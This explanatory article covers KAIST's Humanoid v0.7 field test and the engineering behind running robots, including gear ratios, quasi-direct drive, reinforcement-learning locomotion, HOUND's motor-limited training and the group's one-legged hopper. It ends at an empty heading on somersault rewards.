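# The KAIST humanoid's 2026 field test: running, jumping, moonwalking and kicking a ball

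## What KAIST showed, and the ideas needed to follow it

KAIST Humanoid v0.7 is a human-shaped robot from the Dynamic Robot Control and Design Laboratory at KAIST, a South Korean research university. Hae-Won Park leads the group that designs it. In spring 2026 the laboratory released footage of a field test in which the robot ran across a soccer field, changed direction, jumped, moonwalked and kicked a ball toward a goal. Tech Edition's *South Korean humanoid robot showcases lifelike movement in new test video* had reported on the footage by 25 March, and Fox News brought it to a wide US audience on 5 April. In the Fox News article, *Humanoid robot shows speed and real skill*, James-Rodil (2026) treated the control and repeatability of the movement as more newsworthy than any single stunt.

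KAIST has published little about v0.7. Its news page for the laboratory mentions the humanoid only as the subject of a feature on YTN Science, a Korean television channel. Most of what outsiders can learn about how such a robot works comes from the group's earlier machines, interviews with Park, and other laboratories that document their running humanoids in detail.

### Why running is hard

A walking robot always has a foot on the ground. Running, as Olkin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Chasing Stability*, alternates between a flight phase, when both feet are in the air, and a single-support phase, when one foot is down. During flight the robot has nothing to push against, so its centre of mass follows the arc of a thrown ball whatever the motors do. The robot can move its legs into position for the landing, but it cannot correct a bad take-off until a foot touches the ground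 again.

The ground can push on the robot only while a foot is down, so it must push harder then to make up for the time in the air. Over a full step, the average upward force must equal the robot's weight. If the foot is down for a time T₁ and the robot flies for a time T₂, the average force during contact is the body weight multiplied by (T₁ + T₂)/T₁. With 0.2 seconds of contact and 0.1 seconds of flight, that is 1.5 times body weight. The peak is higher because the force builds up and dies away. If the force follows half a sine wave, the peak is about 2.4 times body weight. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Independently Develops Lower Body Platform for Next-Generation Humanoid Robots* gave a mass of 75 kilograms for the armless two-legged machine that Park's group announced in September 2025. For a machine of that mass, the peak would be about 1,700 newtons through one leg. *Advances,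 challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, a 2026 review by Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, including Park, put the force on running four-legged robots at up to three times body weight.

A humanoid also has very little time to correct a lean, and a correction that arrives half a second late may be useless. A body balanced over one foot tips like a broom standing on its handle, falling faster the further it leans. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, a small lean grows roughly 2.7-fold every 0.3 seconds, so a lean of two degrees becomes about five degrees after 0.3 seconds and about fifteen after 0.6.

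Jumping poses the same problems in a different order, and landing without falling is harder than taking off. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a jump into squat, take-off, flight, landing and recovery to a standing posture, and treats control in the air and on landing as part of the skill.

### Actuators, torque and gears

Each powered joint of a humanoid has an actuator, which consists of a motor, gears and the electronics that control the motor. A cordless screwdriver has similar parts, with a small, fast motor, gears that reduce its speed, and a circuit that controls the current.

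An actuator delivers torque, or turning force, measured in newton-metres. Pushing with 100 newtons on the end of a 0.3-metre wrench applies 30 newton-metres (100 × 0.3) to the nut. Similarly, if the 1,700 newtons of a landing pass 0.1 metres to one side of the knee joint, the actuator must supply 170 newton-metres to stop the leg from folding.

Electric motors work best at high speed and low torque (turning force), and gears convert speed into torque. The gear ratio is the number of turns the motor makes for one turn of the joint. Similarly, a cyclist who shifts down for a hill pedals more turns for each turn of the wheel, which gives the wheel more force but less speed. A ratio of 10 gives the joint about ten times the motor's torque at a tenth of its speed.

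A high gear ratio makes a joint hard to move from outside. It increases friction, and the resistance from the motor's own spinning mass grows with the square of the ratio, so the same rotor is a hundred times harder to speed up through a ratio of 100 than through a ratio of 10. As a result, the leg is almost rigid when the foot strikes the ground. Park told Popular Science, in *Do humanoids dream of becoming human*, that a hammer blow to a linkage on such a gearbox could shatter the gear teeth. His group cut the ratio to about a tenth of the conventional level and used a stronger motor, which engineers call quasi-direct drive.

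### How a robot learns to run

In most recent legged robots, the program that coordinates the joints is a policy, a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. It is similar to a cyclist's sense of balance. A cyclist who wobbles to the left turns the handlebars without being able to write down the rule. Frey and colleagues put these networks at fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers, while language models have billions.

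Engineers set those numbers through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely. Popular Science compares the process to a toddler who falls and gets up again. People have to write the formula for the reward, and much of the skill is in writing it well. In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) trained a humanoid to run with a reward that includes the term exp(−‖v − v*‖²/σ), where v is the robot's actual velocity, v* is the velocity it should have, and σ sets how strict the term is. The term equals 1 when the two velocities match and shrinks toward 0 as the difference between them grows. Other terms reward the robot for staying close to a reference running stride, and small deductions discourage high torque and jerky commands. Training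 searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A badly chosen reward can make training unstable, or can produce a policy that scores well but moves the robot in a way nobody wanted.

Thousands of falls would wreck a real robot, so the practice takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body would move under given torques and contacts. According to Popular Science, Park's team runs about 400 simulated copies of a robot at once, uses their combined experience to train one network, and fits about a year of practice into roughly four hours. If both figures describe the same run, each copy moves at about five and a half times real-time speed. Park said half a day of such training is enough to get a robot walking.

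A policy trained in simulation can fail on hardware because the simulator differs from the real robot. Roboticists call these differences the sim-to-real gap. For example, many simulators assume that a motor can deliver the same torque at any speed, whereas a real motor has less torque available the faster it spins. A policy trained with the simulated motor will command torque that the real one cannot deliver, probably in mid-stride, when the robot needs it most. Park's team therefore put the measured limits of its own motors into the simulation. The robot's low gear ratios also help because they reduce friction in the joints, which makes them behave more like simulated ones.

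Another common remedy is to make the simulation deliberately inconsistent. The Caltech team varied friction, mass and motor properties from one simulated robot to the next and shoved the robots periodically. A policy that can handle all these variations is more likely to handle the real machine, though Frey and colleagues note that it is an average solution, not the best one for any particular robot.

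Trial and error alone can produce gaits that work but look odd. To get human-looking movement, engineers often start from motion capture, which film and game studios use to record an actor's movements and transfer them to an animated character. The Asia Business Daily's *Atlas Robot Masters the 'Ghost Rabona Kick'... Hyundai Motor Unveils Behind-the-Scenes Training* reported in June 2026 that the American company Boston Dynamics taught its Atlas humanoid soccer moves this way. A human recording never fits a robot exactly, so engineers first adapt it to the robot's proportions and joint limits (retargeting), then train a policy to follow the adapted motion without falling (motion tracking). The Caltech team needed only a single stride from a recording of a fast human runner to compute a library of robot strides at speeds from 1.2 to 3.6 metres per second. James-Rodil writes that KAIST's researchers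 also combined reinforcement learning with human movement data for v0.7.

### One cycle of the control loop

After training, the policy runs on the robot in a loop. KAIST has not released the loop's timings for v0.7, but the Caltech team has published its own. Each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds on a Unitree G1, a commercial Chinese humanoid that reached 3.3 metres per second under the team's policy.

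Encoders measure the angle and speed of each of the robot's joints, and an inertial measurement unit, a more precise version of the chip a phone uses to rotate its screen, measures how the body is turning and accelerating. These readings give the robot proprioception, the sense of its own posture and motion. People use the same sense to touch their nose with their eyes shut.

The policy receives these readings, the commanded velocity, its own previous output, and a clock signal that marks the point in the stride. It uses them to compute a target angle for every joint 50 times a second, so at top speed the G1 covers 6.6 centimetres between updates.

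Faster controllers at the motors then turn each target into torque. A common rule is

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

where Kp and Kd are fixed numbers. The rule acts like the spring and damper on a self-closing door: the spring pulls harder the further the door is from shut, and the damper keeps it from slamming. With Kp at 100 newton-metres per radian, a joint that is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its target gets 10 newton-metres. The joint need not ever reach the target. A policy can set an angle that would put the foot below the surface of the ground, and what comes out is a push. The motor driver, the circuit that feeds the motor, supplies the current for the required torque. Frey and colleagues give typical rates of 200 to 1,000 cycles a second for this inner loop, so the torque can change several times while the policy's target stays the same.

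The torques accelerate the limbs, the feet press on the ground, the ground presses back, and the body moves. The sensors measure the new state and the next cycle begins. A small lean grows 2.7-fold in 0.3 seconds, and a policy at this rate runs 15 times in that period.

The control loop uses no camera. Running on proprioception alone is called blind locomotion, and it can be surprisingly sturdy. In the 2025 experiments, Olkin and colleagues ran a G1 on a treadmill at about 2.2 metres per second while they threw dodge balls at it and sent wooden planks down the belt toward its feet. The robot recovered from all six disturbances shown. A viewer could easily think it had seen the planks, but it had no means of detecting the objects and reacted to the effect of the blows on its body.

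### Rehearsed, steered and self-chosen movement

This kind of mistake is easy to make with robot videos because very different ways of controlling a robot can produce the same footage. The robot may be repeating a rehearsed movement, following a human operator's commands, or choosing what to do from what it perceives.

A rehearsed movement follows a sequence that engineers have fixed in advance, usually from a human recording. Olkin and colleagues observe in *Chasing Autonomy* that the most agile humanoid controllers mostly replay single clips of this kind, such as dance routines and kung fu moves. This is still a real achievement in control, because the policy corrects the robot's balance in every cycle, and no two performances are exactly alike. But the sequence doesn't depend on the robot's surroundings, so it would perform the same dance in an empty room or in front of a wall.

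When an operator steers the robot, they supply the direction and speed, and the policy works out how to move the legs. Park's group has worked this way with a one-legged hopping robot. *Design of a 3-DOF Hopping Robot with an Optimized Gearbox* (Choe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports stable, repeated hops in response to user inputs. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) adds that the robot follows forward, backward and sideways commands and recovers from pushes.

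To choose its own movements, a robot needs information about its surroundings and a procedure for turning that information into decisions. The Caltech team gave its G1 both. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, scanned the scene, software built a map of the obstacles, and a planner sent new velocity commands to the running policy. The robot maintained about 2 metres per second outdoors while dodging the obstacles it detected. Park's group has done something comparable with its four-legged robot HOUND, on which it demonstrated a controller that switches between walking, running, jumping and other skills according to the terrain. KAIST announced the controller in July 2026.

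The Caltech design also shows why footage alone rarely reveals whether a person or software is steering a robot. The team trained one running policy to accept velocity commands from either a joystick or a planner. The commands take the same form in both cases, and the legs respond in the same way. A film of the robot swerving around a bench could show a good planner or a good operator, and it is common for the two to share control. In the team's long outdoor runs, an operator set the forward speed by remote control while software used the lidar to keep the robot on course.

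A robot can kick a stationary ball without seeing it. *Kicking Like Humans*, a report from RoboCup Asia-Pacific, the regional branch of the international robot soccer competition, places running and kicking a stationary ball at the level of skill that requires only proprioception. It places dribbling one level higher, among the skills that depend on perceiving the surroundings. If the ball and the robot both start from known spots, a rehearsed run-up and swing will connect. The simplest way to check whether a kick is rehearsed is to move the ball after the robot has set off, because a rehearsed kick will then miss. If the robot still reaches the ball, either an operator is guiding it or a sensor, on its body or beside the field, has located the ball.

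## 2001 to 2023: from HUBO to legs that could run

KAIST had been building humanoids for almost two decades before Park took over the work. Jun-Ho Oh, a professor of mechanical engineering there, began with KHR-0 (2001), a pair of legs with no upper body, which his group used to study how big, heavy and powerful a walking robot should be. KHR-1 added a torso and arms a year later, and KHR-2 added five-fingered hands and a head with two cameras. HUBO followed in January 2005. According to *Development of platform and dynamic walking control for biped humanoid robot* (2007), a doctoral thesis Oh supervised, HUBO stood 125 centimetres tall, weighed 55 kilograms and had 41 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. It walked at 1.25 kilometres per hour, about a quarter of normal human pace.

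### Walking to a plan

Engineers planned the steps of Oh's robots in advance rather than having the robots learn to walk. On KHR-2, an operator set the length and duration of a step, how far the body swayed sideways and how high the feet lifted. The main computer used these numbers to plot a path for each foot, then used geometry to calculate the joint angles needed to follow it. It sent new target angles to the joints every 10 milliseconds, and a small controller at each joint drove the motor to match them.

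Sensors only adjusted the plan. If the trunk tilted because the floor sloped, a gyroscope and an accelerometer detected the tilt and the computer corrected for it. If a foot touched down early or late, the computer shifted the timing of the next movements. Force sensors in the feet let the ankles give a little on landing. The method worked well on a flat floor at low speed, where the robot's movement stayed close to the plan.

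A robot that walks this way needs joints that go exactly where the computer sends them. KHR-2's main joints therefore used harmonic drives, compact gears with a high ratio and almost no play between the teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on its outside. The plug presses the cup against a rigid toothed ring that has slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, so the motor must turn 100 times to turn the joint once.

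HUBO 2, which followed in 2008, could run with such joints, but only at about 3 kilometres per hour, slower than most people walk.

### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

Oh's group had its greatest success in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that rewarded steadiness. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, created it after the Fukushima nuclear accident to encourage the development of robots for disaster work. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015) describes the June 2015 final, in which 23 teams had an hour to get their robots through eight tasks on battery power and over a deliberately poor communication link. The tasks included driving a vehicle, climbing out of it, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs.

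Oh led KAIST's team with In-So Kweon, an electrical engineer, and researchers from the university's spin-off Rainbow (KAIST College of Engineering, 2015). Their robot, DRC-HUBO, was 1.8 metres tall and weighed 80 kilograms. It completed all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds and won the $2 million first prize. Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency’s challenge* named IHMC Robotics of Pensacola, Florida, as the runner-up.

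DRC-HUBO did much of the course on its knees, which had wheels. It could kneel to roll in a stable position, then stand up to climb or reach. IEEE Spectrum reported that other strong teams lost time to setbacks while DRC-HUBO made no mistakes. Two years earlier, in *KAIST's HUBO ready for DARPA's robotics challenge trials* (2013), KAIST had described a version that kept stable on rough ground by swinging its arms down and using them as front legs. Both designs suited a contest where a fall could lose a team the prize, but neither brought a humanoid closer to running.

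Park's background was in running robots. His CV lists a 2012 doctorate from the University of Michigan, where he worked on MABEL, a two-legged robot with springs in its drive that could walk and run. He then spent three years in Sangbae Kim's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working on the four-legged running robot MIT Cheetah 2. After a professorship in Illinois, he joined KAIST in February 2019 and became director of its Humanoid Robot Research Center, the home of HUBO, in February 2020.

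### What a high gear ratio does to a running leg

Two formulas explain why HUBO's joints suited slow, precise movement and were a poor choice for running. The first gives the benefit of gears:

joint torque = gear ratio × motor torque × efficiency

Efficiency is the share of the torque that remains after friction in the gears. A motor that produces 1 newton-metre delivers 80 newton-metres through a ratio of 100 at 80% efficiency. A small motor can therefore hold up a heavy limb with little current. This limits heating, because the heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current.

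The cost appears when something tries to move the joint from outside:

reflected inertia = gear ratio² × rotor inertia

A motor's rotor is the part that spins, and its inertia measures how hard it is to speed up. Reflected inertia is that inertia as felt at the joint. With a gear ratio of 100, the rotor must gain speed 100 times as fast as the joint, which takes 100 times the torque at the rotor. The gears multiply that torque by another 100 at the joint, so the reflected inertia is 10,000 times the rotor's own inertia.

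A higher gear ratio makes a motor's rotor resist sudden leg movements much more. KAIST lists a rotor inertia of 0.00088 kilogram-square-metres for the knee motor of HOUND, the four-legged robot that Park's group built for fast running. With HOUND's actual knee gear ratio of about 7.9, the rotor resists a sudden movement about as much as a 0.45-kilogram weight at the end of the robot's 35-centimetre shin would. With a ratio of 100, it would resist as much as a 72-kilogram weight there.

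This hardly matters at HUBO's walking speed, because the joints accelerate slowly. It even helps, because a bump barely moves a joint from its planned angle. In *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, Wensing, Wang and colleagues accept that a robot carrying loads at low speed could save energy with a higher gear ratio, but warn that too high a ratio can break the robot's leg when its foot hits the ground.

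They analysed the impact with a simple model in which a motor connects a heavy body to a light leg. The ground has to stop only the leg if the joint moves freely, but the whole robot if the joint is locked. Real joints fall in between, depending on their reflected inertia. With values close to those of the MIT Cheetah (a 32-kilogram body, a 3-kilogram leg and a hard floor), their formula gives an effective mass of about 4 kilograms at the foot. A landing at 1 metre per second produces a peak force of about 2,000 newtons. Increasing the gear ratio tenfold with the same motor raises the effective mass to 27 kilograms and the peak force to about 5,500 newtons.

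Software can do little about this peak because, in the model, it comes within 10 milliseconds of touchdown, before a controller could detect the impact, compute a response and get a heavy gear train moving. Running robots have little time to react in any case. At 6 metres per second, the MIT Cheetah's feet stayed on the ground for only about 60 milliseconds per stride.

A spring between the motor and the leg, as in MABEL and many other robots, can soften the impact. But the motor then has to push through the spring, which slows its control over the force at the foot. In the same model, a spring like the one in the four-legged robot StarlETH lowers the leg's fastest natural rate of changing force from about 80 cycles a second to 13.5.

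### Quasi-direct drive

Popular Science credits MIT with first proposing the quasi-direct drive that Park's group adopted, which combines a strong motor with very little gearing. *Actuator design for high force proprioceptive control in fast legged locomotion*, a 2012 conference paper by Seok, Wang and colleagues, describes the early work. They built a prototype front leg without force sensors and estimated the force of an impact from the motors alone. Their average error was between 4% and 5% of the full range of the sensor used for comparison. The estimate is possible only because forces pass through the gears easily in both directions, so a push on the foot reaches the motor with little loss.

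A motor with no gears would do this even better, but it would have to be very large. Wensing and colleagues calculated that a direct-drive motor for the MIT Cheetah could have been 76 centimetres across and 5 millimetres thick. They chose the widest motor that fitted into a 12.5-centimetre space and added a single set of gears with a ratio of 5.8.

Park describes cutting the gear ratio to about a tenth of the usual level. If the ratio falls from 100 to 10 and the motor stays the same, the reflected inertia falls a hundredfold, but the joint torque also falls tenfold. To lift the same load, the robot needs a motor with about ten times the torque, or slightly less if the simpler gears lose less of it.

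A stronger motor also has a heavier rotor, so the robot never gets the full hundredfold reduction in reflected inertia. If engineers get the extra torque by putting ten identical motors on one shaft, rotor inertia rises tenfold, and the joint's reflected inertia falls only to a tenth of its original value. The motors also weigh ten times as much.

A wider motor avoids the extra weight, because torque grows with the square of the radius. MIT's *Optimal Actuator Design* recommends the largest possible radius and the smallest possible ratio for this reason. But widening a motor moves the rotor's mass outwards. A motor with twice the radius and half the length has the same mass, twice the torque and four times the rotor inertia. Halving the gear ratio as well leaves the reflected inertia unchanged.

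Wensing and colleagues reached this result themselves, for idealized gears without mass or friction. In their analysis, a wide motor has an advantage with real gears because it needs fewer and smaller ones, which add less friction, mass and inertia.

### Choosing HOUND's gears

HOUND was the first robot on which Park's KAIST group combined these ideas into a fast runner. If the gear ratio in a leg like HOUND's is too low, the motors need high currents and overheat. If it is too high, the motors have to spin faster than their supply voltage allows, and they waste torque speeding up and slowing down their own rotors as the legs swing back and forth.

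*Design of KAIST HOUND, a Quadruped Robot Platform* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer search for the gear ratio that gave the best compromise for a trot at 3 metres per second. The search minimised a penalty function for running at that speed and also took account of heat in the motor controllers.

The computer could also change the number of teeth on each gear. This makes the search harder, because a gear can have 37 or 38 teeth but not 37.4. Engineers call a problem that mixes whole numbers with continuous quantities a mixed-integer optimization. Including the teeth from the start prevents the search from choosing an ideal ratio that no real set of gears can produce, or one whose gears do not fit into the leg.

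HOUND has a gear ratio of 4 at the joints that swing the leg forwards and sideways, and 119/15, or about 7.9, at the knee. With a maximum motor torque of 50 newton-metres, the knee could in principle deliver almost 400 newton-metres before losses. Wensing and colleagues estimate that a 75-kilogram person needs about 200 newton-metres of knee torque to jump. HOUND is lighter, at 45 kilograms, and spreads its weight over more legs. Choe and colleagues designed a gearbox with a higher ratio for the heavier two-legged machine that the group planned next.

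HOUND's first controller used model predictive control rather than learning. In this method, a computer calculates a short stretch of future movement, picks the best forces for it, applies the first of them and starts again. With this controller the robot reached its target of 3 metres per second, climbed a 22-degree slope, walked 3.2 kilometres and crossed a 35-centimetre obstacle. The group turned to reinforcement learning to make the robot go much faster, and the limits of the motors then became the main difficulty.

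### Why a motor weakens as it speeds up

A spinning motor is also a generator. As its magnets pass the windings, they produce a voltage that opposes the supply, and this back-voltage grows with speed. Only the remaining voltage can drive current through the windings. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, start from this relation:

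V = i × R + ω/Kv

Here V is the voltage applied to the motor, i is the current, R is the resistance of the windings, ω is the speed of the motor, and Kv is a constant that makes ω/Kv the back-voltage. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so torque = Kt × i, where Kt is another constant of the motor. Since V cannot exceed the voltage of the battery, the largest torque at a given speed is

maximum torque = Kt × (battery voltage − ω/Kv) / R

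For example, a motor might run on an 80-volt battery and have a resistance of 1 ohm, a torque of 0.7 newton-metres per ampere and a back-voltage of 0.7 volts for each radian per second. At standstill, the full 80 volts drive 80 amperes through the windings, which gives 56 newton-metres. At 50 radians per second, the back-voltage is 35 volts, so the current falls to 45 amperes and the torque to 31.5 newton-metres. At 100 radians per second, the torque is only 7 newton-metres, and at about 114 it reaches zero.

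A separate limit applies at low speed. Very high currents overheat the windings. They also saturate the iron in the motor, so each additional ampere adds less torque. Shin and colleagues capped the torque at the point where it falls 20% below what it would be if it stayed proportional to current.

A motor has more torque available when it slows a joint down than when it speeds it up, because the back-voltage then works in the same direction as the battery. At 50 radians per second, the motor in the example has 115 volts to drive its current when braking, compared with 45 when accelerating, although the torque cap would limit braking before the voltage did. Braking torque matters for running because a leg has to absorb the landing before it can push off.

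### Putting the limit into the simulator

Simulators often ignore this fall in torque because a standard robot description file lists only one maximum torque and one maximum speed for each joint. A policy can then learn to run fast with torques the real motors cannot produce.

Shin and colleagues corrected the torque at every step of the simulation. The policy set a target angle for each joint 100 times a second, and a spring-and-damper rule turned the target into a joint torque. The simulator then converted the joint's torque and speed into the motor's. For HOUND, it had to convert the hip and knee together, because their motors sit in one unit and turning the hip also turns part of the knee's gears. If a motor could not deliver the requested torque at its current speed, the simulator reduced the torque to the maximum available at that speed. It then converted the result back to a joint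 torque and applied it to the simulated leg.

As a result, an impossible command brought the policy no benefit in the simulator. It also lowered the reward, which included a penalty for abrupt changes in the commands. The policy therefore learned to issue less demanding commands. Each round of training collected 160,000 commands, and the share that exceeded the motor's limits settled at a lower level than in training without the correction.

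In the 2023 work, Park's team used torque limits that any buyer can find on a motor's specification sheet, so other laboratories can use the method with motors they have bought. Popular Science instead describes the limits as data the team had because it built its own motors. The team did measure how torque depends on current at high loads, and used that curve on the real robot to send the right current for each torque.

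### How the gait changed

The corrected simulator alone did not produce a good gait. In early training, the policy loaded one side of the body more than the other, and a single overloaded motor limited the whole robot. The team added a reward for trotting, in which one front leg and the opposite hind leg are on the ground while the other two are in the air. This spread the load more evenly.

The team also penalized feet that came down fast, because a hard landing can cause a bounce that the simulator did not reproduce. It replaced HOUND's cylindrical feet as well. A full cylinder or sphere rolls smoothly at any angle, but a running leg touches the ground only within a certain range of angles, so the new foot kept just the part of the sphere used in the simulated runs. This cut the lower leg to 38% of its original mass and made it much easier to swing.

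The team began training with commanded speeds of no more than 1.5 metres per second and gradually raised them to 7. When a command was far above the robot's current speed, the robot tended to stand still, which avoided a fall, so the team also raised the commands gradually within each attempt. The penalties for torque and joint speed grew as the robot ran faster, until ignoring the command earned more reward than following it. The team therefore increased the reward for matching the commanded speed as training went on. Training took about six hours on a single workstation.

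At top speed, each leg completed a cycle in a quarter of a second. Measurements from the robot showed the knee motor working at the edge of its braking limit early in each ground contact, much as it had in the simulator. The policy had learned to use the extra torque a motor can produce when braking.

### The results on the treadmill and the track

HOUND reached 6.5 metres per second on a treadmill. The team raised the speed in increments of 0.5 metres per second and counted each one as a success if the robot kept up for 10 seconds. At 7 metres per second it drifted backwards off the belt.

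The most informative result comes from a policy whose training ignored the motor limits. It also ran at 6.5 metres per second in the simulator, but on the real robot it reached only 4.5 and fell at 5. Below about 3 metres per second, accounting for the limits made no difference because the motors stayed within them anyway.

In the team's tests of the other changes, the best speed was 6.0 metres per second without the reward for trotting and 5.5 with the original feet. These are single best results in steps of 0.5, so they show only roughly how much each change contributed. But the motor limit made a difference of four steps, more than either of the other changes.

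At 6.5 metres per second, HOUND was the fastest electric legged robot at the time. The previous record, 6.4 metres per second, belonged to MIT Cheetah 2, which Park had helped to develop. The difference is smaller than one speed increment in the treadmill test.

In October 2023 HOUND ran 100 metres on an athletics track in 19.87 seconds, an average of about 5 metres per second from a standing start. KAIST announced the run as a Guinness World Record for a four-legged robot. HOUND reached 5.9 metres per second on the track, less than on the treadmill, and the team suspected that the soft surface slowed it. It completed the distance in all nine attempts without a fall, which is better evidence of a reliable controller than one fast run.

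A four-legged robot called BP2 has since run much faster, covering 100 metres in 12.2 seconds and reaching 10.74 metres per second outdoors. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*. They cite the HOUND work, in which speed rose 44%, from 4.5 to 6.5 metres per second, as evidence that a better motor model can make a robot faster. But they question the preference for light legs that HOUND inherited from the MIT Cheetah. In their calculations, the swinging masses of heavier legs can assist one another's motion through the body, which reduces the peak torque the motors must supply.

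Park's group has also built a successor, HOUND 2, with its own motors, motor drivers and gears, and a gear ratio of 6. KAIST says it is faster than both the first HOUND and a human, but does not give a speed.

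## 2025: a one-legged hopper and a pair of running legs

Park's group already had HOUND running on four legs when it turned to human-shaped robots, and it began with a one-legged machine. According to Popular Science, the reasoning was that if the learning method could handle the hardest case, two legs would not be a problem. A one-legged robot has to correct a bad landing with the same foot it landed on, while a four-legged robot that slips has other feet to stand on and a two-legged robot can catch itself with its free leg.

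Choe and colleagues also describe the hopper as an intermediate prototype for a two-legged robot with 13 joints, six in each leg and one at the waist. The hopper has three joints, so the group could test new motors, gears and electronics at human scale without building all 13.

The hopper has a knee and an ankle but no hip, so tests on it can show only a limited amount about two legs. A runner who starts to tip forward swings the free leg further ahead from the hip and lands on it, but the hopper has no free leg. It is a severe test of balance and landing, but for two legs, a method that works on it still has to learn where to put one foot while the other is on the ground.

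### A leg of human proportions

The team modelled the hopper on the leg of a man who is 165 centimetres tall and weighs 75 kilograms. Its calf is 41 centimetres long and weighs 3.89 kilograms, compared with 40.8 centimetres and 3.56 kilograms for the man. A dummy mass replaces the missing hip and brings the whole robot to 12.45 kilograms. Choe and colleagues give the hopper's length with a straight knee as both 84 and 89 centimetres, and the thigh, calf and foot add up to 84.

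Many earlier hopping robots landed on a point, like a pogo stick, which makes contact with the ground simpler to control. The KAIST hopper has a flat foot about 20 centimetres long and 10 wide. It can stand still on this foot and push off from the heel or the toe, but if it lands on an edge, the ankle has to bring the foot flat without tipping the robot over.

The knee motor is in the thigh and turns the calf through a linkage. Two motors in the calf move the ankle together. The foot tilts up or down when they move its linkages in the same direction, and sideways when they move them in opposite directions. All three motors sit near the top of their part of the leg, which makes that part easier to swing.

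The hopper has no room for a battery or a control computer. Both stand beside it, and a cable connects them to the leg.

The group designed the motors, gears and motor drivers itself. The knee has a stronger and slower actuator than the ankle:

| | Knee actuator | Each ankle actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Gear ratio | 20 | 8 |
| Peak torque | 320 newton-metres | 176 newton-metres |
| Top speed | 10 radians per second | 20 radians per second |
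| Mass | 2.27 kilograms | 1.1 kilograms |

Park's description of gear ratios at about a tenth of the conventional level fits the ankle better than the knee, whose ratio of 20 would be a fifth of a conventional 100. The knee's reflected inertia is correspondingly higher than HOUND's. Given the rotor inertia Choe and colleagues list, the knee motor resists sudden movement about as much as a 2.2-kilogram weight at the end of the calf would, compared with 0.45 kilograms for HOUND.

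### The knee gearbox

The knee actuator needed a gear ratio of 20 and a hole through its middle, so that cables could run along the joint's axis without twisting or snagging. An ordinary planetary gearbox, like the one in the hopper's ankle, can hardly provide both. Its central sun gear drives several planet gears, which roll around the inside of a toothed ring. The ratio is the number of ring teeth divided by the number of sun teeth, plus 1. The knee motor has space for a ring of 132 teeth, so a ratio of 20 would require a sun gear with about 7 teeth. That gear would be roughly 4 millimetres across, with no room for a cable.

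The team instead used a 3K compound planetary gearbox, which has one fixed ring and another that drives the knee. Each planet has two sets of teeth on the same body, one for each ring, and the output depends on the small difference between them.

The chosen gears have 44 teeth on the sun, 44 and 32 on the two parts of each planet, 132 on the fixed ring and 120 on the output ring. As the planets travel once around the sun, their 44-tooth parts roll along the 132 fixed teeth, so each planet spins backwards three times relative to the frame that holds it. Its 32-tooth part pushes the output ring back by 3 × 32 = 96 teeth. The trip around the sun also carries the ring forward by a full turn, or 120 teeth, so the ring moves forward by 24 teeth overall, a fifth of a turn. The sun turns four times to send the planets around once, so it turns 20 times for one turn of the knee.

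Small changes in the number of teeth can change this ratio a lot, and only certain combinations fit together. The team therefore used a mixed-integer optimization, as it had for HOUND. The search minimised

J = (1/sun)² + (fixed ring − D/M)² + (planet, first part)² + (planet, second part)² + (output ring)²

where each name stands for a number of teeth, D is the inner diameter of the motor's rotor and M is the tooth size. The first term favours a large sun gear, which leaves room for the hole. The second favours a fixed ring that just fits inside the rotor, and the others keep the remaining gears small and light. The first term is tiny next to the rest, but once the ring's size is set, smaller planets leave space for a larger sun anyway.

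The solver was also limited to designs with a ratio of exactly 20, gears that meshed, and planets that fit around the sun without touching one another or the frame between them. The rotor's inner diameter is 79.4 millimetres and each tooth adds 0.6 millimetres to a gear's diameter, so the fixed ring could have at most 132 teeth. The whole gearbox fits inside the motor, which keeps the actuator flat, and the hole is 12 millimetres wide.

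### Learning to hop

An operator steers the hopper with a joystick, and the policy that moves its leg receives no camera images. The team adapted the policy from one of its earlier controllers, which learned through two kinds of reward.

The first kind gives the policy a small penalty while a quantity such as the body's height or a joint's angle stays within a set range, and a steeply rising penalty outside it. The team used these limits to impose a regular hopping rhythm and to make the foot clear the ground. The second kind rewards the policy for matching the commanded speed, as the Caltech team's reward did, and penalises it when the foot slips. The team set a wide limit on speed errors, up to 0.6 metres per second in either direction, because it prioritised stable hopping over accurate speed.

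At a standstill, the policy switches to a standing mode in which it must keep the centre of mass within 4 centimetres forwards or backwards, and 2 centimetres sideways, of the middle of the foot.

A second network estimates what the sensors do not measure directly, including the body's speed, whether the foot is touching the ground and the height of the ground around it. The simulator provides exact values for all of these, so the network can learn to infer them from a short history of joint and body movements. For example, a foot that stops 8 centimetres higher than expected has probably landed on a step.

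In the experiments, the hopper hopped repeatedly forwards and backwards. The operator set its speed to 0.8 metres per second, but Choe and colleagues do not report how closely the robot matched this. Using the same controller, it hopped onto a platform about 8.5 centimetres high. When a person pushed it with a foot, it hopped several times and recovered its balance. Apart from the cable to the battery and computer, it had no outside support.

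The paper reports no success rates, so we can't tell much about how reliable the hopper was. The tests also put a much smaller load on the leg than a full-sized humanoid would. The knee actuator is powerful enough for a 75-kilogram robot, and here it had to lift about a sixth of that. The somersault was the harder test of the motor because it took the knee to both its maximum torque and its maximum speed.

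### Three rewards for a somersault

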